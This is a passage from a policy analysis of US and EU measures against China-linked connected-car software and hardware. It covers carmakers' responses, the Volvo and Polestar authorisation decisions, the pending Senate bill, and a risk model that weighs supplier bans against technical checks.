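Ford had to ask for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV that it builds in China. It planned to start importing the 2027 model in January 2027 and wanted an authorisation by then. Ford says its developers in the United States supply the software, but workers in China install it. The ban therefore reaches even a car whose software comes from the United States. The remaining risk is that someone at the factory tampers with the software. A signature check in the finished car could detect tampering,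 as long as the factory cannot also replace the check.

General Motors also builds a car in China for American buyers, the Buick Envision. It plans to move production to Kansas from 2028 and has given some suppliers until 2027 to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains. Setting the deadline well before the hardware ban starts is sensible, because so much Chinese hardware comes from Tier 2 and Tier 3 firms. The Nautilus and the Envision made up only 1.7% of the two companies' US sales in 2024, according to Rhodium Group, so searching the supply chain will probably cost more than losing either model would.

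The delay between the two dates affects Quectel, a Chinese firm whose communications modules connect cars to the mobile network. The modules' firmware is exempt from the software ban, although other code that runs on them may not be. A carmaker can therefore import a 2028 model with a Quectel module into the United States if the covered software comes from elsewhere, but for model year 2030 it has to replace the module or get an authorisation.

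The Italian tyre maker Pirelli, which has a large Chinese shareholder, warned that the rule might ban one of its products. The Italian government then limited the number of board members this shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli announced in May 2026 that it would make the product in the United States.

Other companies divide their business by market. Tesla sources about 95% of the components for its Shanghai cars locally and does not sell those cars in the United States. Volkswagen's software company, CARIAD, had planned for its European and Chinese teams to jointly develop software for automated driving at Level 3 and above, for use worldwide. The US rule hinders that plan. Separate software for each market should make it harder for a state to reach every car through one supplier, but carmakers lose the savings from developing one version for all markets.

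Legal duties have clearly changed what manufacturers do. The rule works where the car industry's voluntary standards are weak, because manufacturers can see what it forbids and when, and would lose the right to sell their cars if they ignored it. It is much harder to say whether the cars have become safer, since nobody has published a comparison of the software before and after the rule.

### Volvo and Polestar

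The Chinese carmaker Geely has a majority stake in both Volvo Cars and Polestar. In 2024 Rhodium Group warned that the rule could force Volvo either to restructure or to leave the American market, where it made 18% of its sales in 2023. It added that a specific authorisation might allow Volvo to avoid both. In May 2026 Volvo announced that it had received an authorisation, which it needed because of its ownership. It still has to meet the rule's other requirements for the cars it sells in the United States.

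A month later the bureau refused Polestar. *Polestar says the Commerce Department is banning US sales of its cars* (Isidore, 2026) reports that none of the models Polestar sells in the US come from China. Volvo's plant in South Carolina makes the Polestar 3, and a factory in South Korea makes the Polestar 4. Polestar may sell its existing stock but no cars from model year 2027 onwards.

Polestar says it never learned why the US shut it out. Kothari's *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out* quotes a letter to dealers in which Polestar's head of US government affairs wrote that the Polestar 3 is essentially the same car as Volvo's EX90 and uses "the same software stack". If the letter is accurate, the software cannot explain why the bureau treated the two companies differently. The bureau may have found Volvo better protected against its owner's influence or been more satisfied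 with its safeguards. Political support may also have helped Volvo, since Sweden's trade minister said he had worked closely with the company on its application and that Polestar had not asked for the same help. The article also reports discounts of $25,000 on Polestar's remaining cars.

Polestar's account deserves some caution. The rule gives a company 45 days to appeal, and the official who decides the appeal must give written reasons. Polestar did not appeal, although an appeal was the most direct way to get the explanation it says it wants. A dealer in New Jersey claims in a lawsuit that the company had planned to leave the United States for two years and used the refusal as cover. About 80% of Polestar's sales were already in Europe.

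Other companies cannot learn much from the two decisions. A carmaker with a Chinese shareholder would like to know which safeguards the bureau accepts so that it can adopt them. The bureau has to keep some details confidential, but it could publish general reasons without revealing trade secrets or a car's security weaknesses.

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

A later administration could withdraw the rule. The Connected Vehicle Security Act, which Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin introduced in April 2026, would put a similar ban into law. It would prohibit the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

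The bill had trouble in the Senate at first. Li (2026) reported in July, in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, that Ted Cruz, the chairman of the commerce committee, had warned that it would need substantial revision before it could become law. Much of the argument was over ownership. The original text banned cars from companies with more than 15% Chinese ownership, according to Shaikh in *US Could Ban China-Linked Connected Cars as Bipartisan Push Gathers Steam*. That would have included Mercedes-Benz. The state-owned carmaker BAIC owns 9.98% of Mercedes-Benz and Geely's founder owns 9.69%, almost 20% in total, according to *Want a $25,000 Chinese EV In Your Driveway?* on the car news site AutoSpies.

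A fixed ownership percentage is easy to apply but is a poor measure of control. Two passive investors with 10% each may have less influence than one with 12% and a seat on the board. The negotiators relaxed the test for passive shareholders. They also dropped the restrictions on batteries, except those on battery management systems. This is reasonable on security grounds because the management system contains the software that could disable the car. AutoSpies notes that the battery change should also protect Ford's licensing deal with the Chinese battery maker CATL.

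The bill's sponsors announced an agreement between the two chambers on 2 December 2026. Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026) reported two days later that the House was due to consider the bill the following week. The bill would allow cars already on the road to stay in use. It would not ban Chinese lidars but would require the Commerce Department to study their risks, so lidar would remain one of the gaps in the present rule for now.

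As of early December the bill was not law. Its backers wanted the Senate to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, using a voice vote, which a single senator can block. It would then need the signature of President Trump, who has suggested letting Chinese carmakers build factories in the United States.

### Europe drops the country list

The European Union has moved in the other direction. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would have let it designate a country as a source of cyber risk. The EU could then have excluded suppliers with ties to that country from critical infrastructure.

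In late November the member states removed the power to designate countries. TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, based on Politico's reporting, attributes this to fears that Beijing would retaliate economically. *ΕΕ: Τελικά η Κίνα δεν απειλεί την κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026), from the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, adds that the Netherlands had asked the other states to consider the risk of retaliation, and that the EU had just agreed with China to limit imports of Chinese electric cars. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels called the change a constructive step. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU could lose geopolitical influence if it won't even name the countries concerned.

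Under the revised text, the EU could still ban or remove an individual company's equipment. It would examine non-technical risk factors in assessments of whole sectors, like the EU coordinated assessment of vehicles. A supplier's home country could therefore still count against it, but the authorities would need to make a case for each company. This is fairer to suppliers but slower, and by the time the authorities finish with one lidar maker, carmakers might have switched to another from the same country. The text still has to go through the legislative procedure, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

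The retreat illustrates how a state can use trade to protect access its companies already have. However, the governments also had legal and diplomatic reasons to avoid calling an entire country a threat, so fear of retaliation may not fully explain the decision.

### Banning some suppliers or checking all of them

Supporters of bans argue that if tests cannot settle whether a supplier coerced by a foreign state is safe, a government can at least decide who writes the software. Such a supplier knows its product better than any inspector, can submit a clean version for testing and send an altered one later, and might use a backdoor that no efficient method can find. The Commerce Department accordingly considers the industry's voluntary standards inadequate against states with privileged access to their companies.

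Waiting for proof can also be expensive. The US government ordered many telecoms operators to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment they had already installed, and Congress has provided almost $5 billion to replace it. Replacing driving software in millions of cars might be even harder, because a carmaker has to redesign and test the whole system around it.

Opponents reply that a supplier's origin is a poor guide to whether someone will tamper with its products. Crypto AG was a Swiss company, and the CIA secretly owned half of it. Volkswagen deceived regulators without any foreign government's help. The researchers who took control of Jeeps and Subarus did so without working for either company, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same. To justify its rule, the bureau cites malware that China has placed in American infrastructure networks, but that is evidence of hacking, which a ban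 on suppliers does not prevent.

This argument leads to technical assurance, meaning the same strict checks and controls for every manufacturer. Rhodium Group found the EU closer to this view in 2024, because European officials regarded industry standards as a defence against any attacker. Assurance could also cover the Level 2 systems and sensors that the US rule leaves out. However, many of the available checks depend on information from the supplier, which customers cannot trust if the supplier has been coerced.

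A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let $h$ be the annual chance that hackers manipulate a fleet, $c$ the chance that a state does so through the present supplier, and $c_0$ the same chance with a replacement supplier from a less risky country. Suppose checks stop a share $a_h$ of the hackers' attacks and a share $a_c$ of the coerced supplier's. For small probabilities, the remaining risk is roughly

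$$R_{\text{ban}} = h + c_0, \qquad R_{\text{checks}} = (1-a_h)\,h + (1-a_c)\,c.$$

For illustration, let $h$ be 0.5%, $c_0$ 0.05%, $a_h$ 60% and $a_c$ 10%. A ban then leaves a risk of 0.55%. Checks leave 1.1% if $c$ is 1%, twice the risk under a ban, but only 0.38% if $c$ is 0.2%. The two policies leave the same risk when $c$ is about 0.39%.

Supporters of each policy can agree about how backdoors work and still disagree about which policy is better, because they disagree about how often a state would use a supplier. Nobody knows $c$ well enough to settle this, but a government can partly control $a_c$. Scanning models may stop few coerced suppliers, while taking away suppliers' signing keys and comparing every update could stop more. If such measures raised $a_c$ to 50%, checks would be better for any $c$ below 0.7%.

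A government can also combine a ban with checks, which in the example leaves a risk of about 0.25%, lower than either policy alone. Specific authorisations already do this to some extent, because they let a company whose ownership would otherwise bar it stay in the market if it accepts extra controls.

The case for a ban is strongest for software that can steer or brake a car and that its maker can update remotely, because a successful attack could kill people and inspection is least reliable for this kind of software. Checks are probably enough for a simple sensor without a network connection. The current US rule does not quite follow this reasoning, because it covers a Bluetooth chip but not a Level 2 system that steers the car on a motorway.

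### Is security a cover for protection?

Beijing calls the European proposal "blatant protectionism". According to Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* (2026), China also argued that the proposal interfered with member states' responsibility for national security. Some economists suspect that the American measures are protectionist too.

There is plenty of evidence of economic motives, especially in the American bill. Tariffs of more than 100% already kept Chinese electric cars out of the United States before the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the sponsors talk at length about subsidies, jobs and unfair competition. Representative John Moolenaar also mentions data collection as a national security threat, but Moreno talks only about industry and accuses China of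 "pumping automotive fentanyl" into the country. Carmakers and unions support the bill, and changes to its text protect some of their business interests.

But a policy with a selfish motive can still address a real danger, and the original rule's scope matches the danger more closely than the bill's sponsors might suggest. The rule imposes costs on Ford and General Motors, covers Russia, which exports hardly any cars, and leaves most Chinese parts unrestricted. A government interested only in protecting domestic suppliers would have restricted those parts first. Volvo's authorisation is harder to interpret. The bureau may accept good safeguards from a Chinese-owned company, or Washington may have wanted to avoid losing jobs in South Carolina, a motive that Rhodium Group had pointed out in 2024.

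Trump's idea of Chinese factories in the United States shows the difference between the economic and security motives for a ban. The factories would address much of the economic complaint by creating American jobs. They would do almost nothing to prevent malicious updates, because engineers in Shenzhen would still write the software. Someone who supports a ban for security reasons should oppose the factories unless control over the software also moves to the United States.

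### Does moving the code or the shares remove the leverage?

The companies' responses can also be judged by which kind of power over the software each one takes away from a foreign state.

| Change | Power it removes or weakens | Power the state may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Moving production to another country | Access to cars at the factory | Everything that works through software |
| Selling the company, with the engineers still in China | The owner's control over appointments and budgets | Legal power over the engineers |
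| Moving the engineers, with the same owner | Legal power over their daily work | Orders through the owner, pressure on relatives |
| Limiting a shareholder's board seats | Influence over management | Informal contacts, the threat to sell the shares |
| Giving an independent company the signing keys | The ability to send updates directly | A backdoor that the independent company fails to notice |

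Moving production out of China is the least effective response. Polestar did not get an authorisation even though none of its American models came from China. A sale can also achieve almost nothing if the new owner keeps buying updates from the same office in Shanghai. The US rule addresses this by covering who designed and developed the software as well as who owns the company. Rhodium Group also warned that the rule's broad definition of control would make it risky for Chinese firms to set up nominally independent companies abroad.

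Moving engineers out of China is probably the most valuable step, since a person in Munich can refuse an order from Beijing, call a lawyer and talk to the police. The full effect takes time because the team brings its old code along, and a model trained in China may pass some of its behaviour on to later versions. Engineers with family in China and managers who hope to return can still be vulnerable to pressure. To reduce the remaining risk, a company would have to keep the Chinese parent out of its development systems and retrain important models on data it controls.

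A foreign state can also have leverage over a carmaker through access to its market, wherever the carmaker's software is written. The threat of losing sales in China may be enough to make a German carmaker keep a Chinese supplier, even if all of its software comes from Germany.
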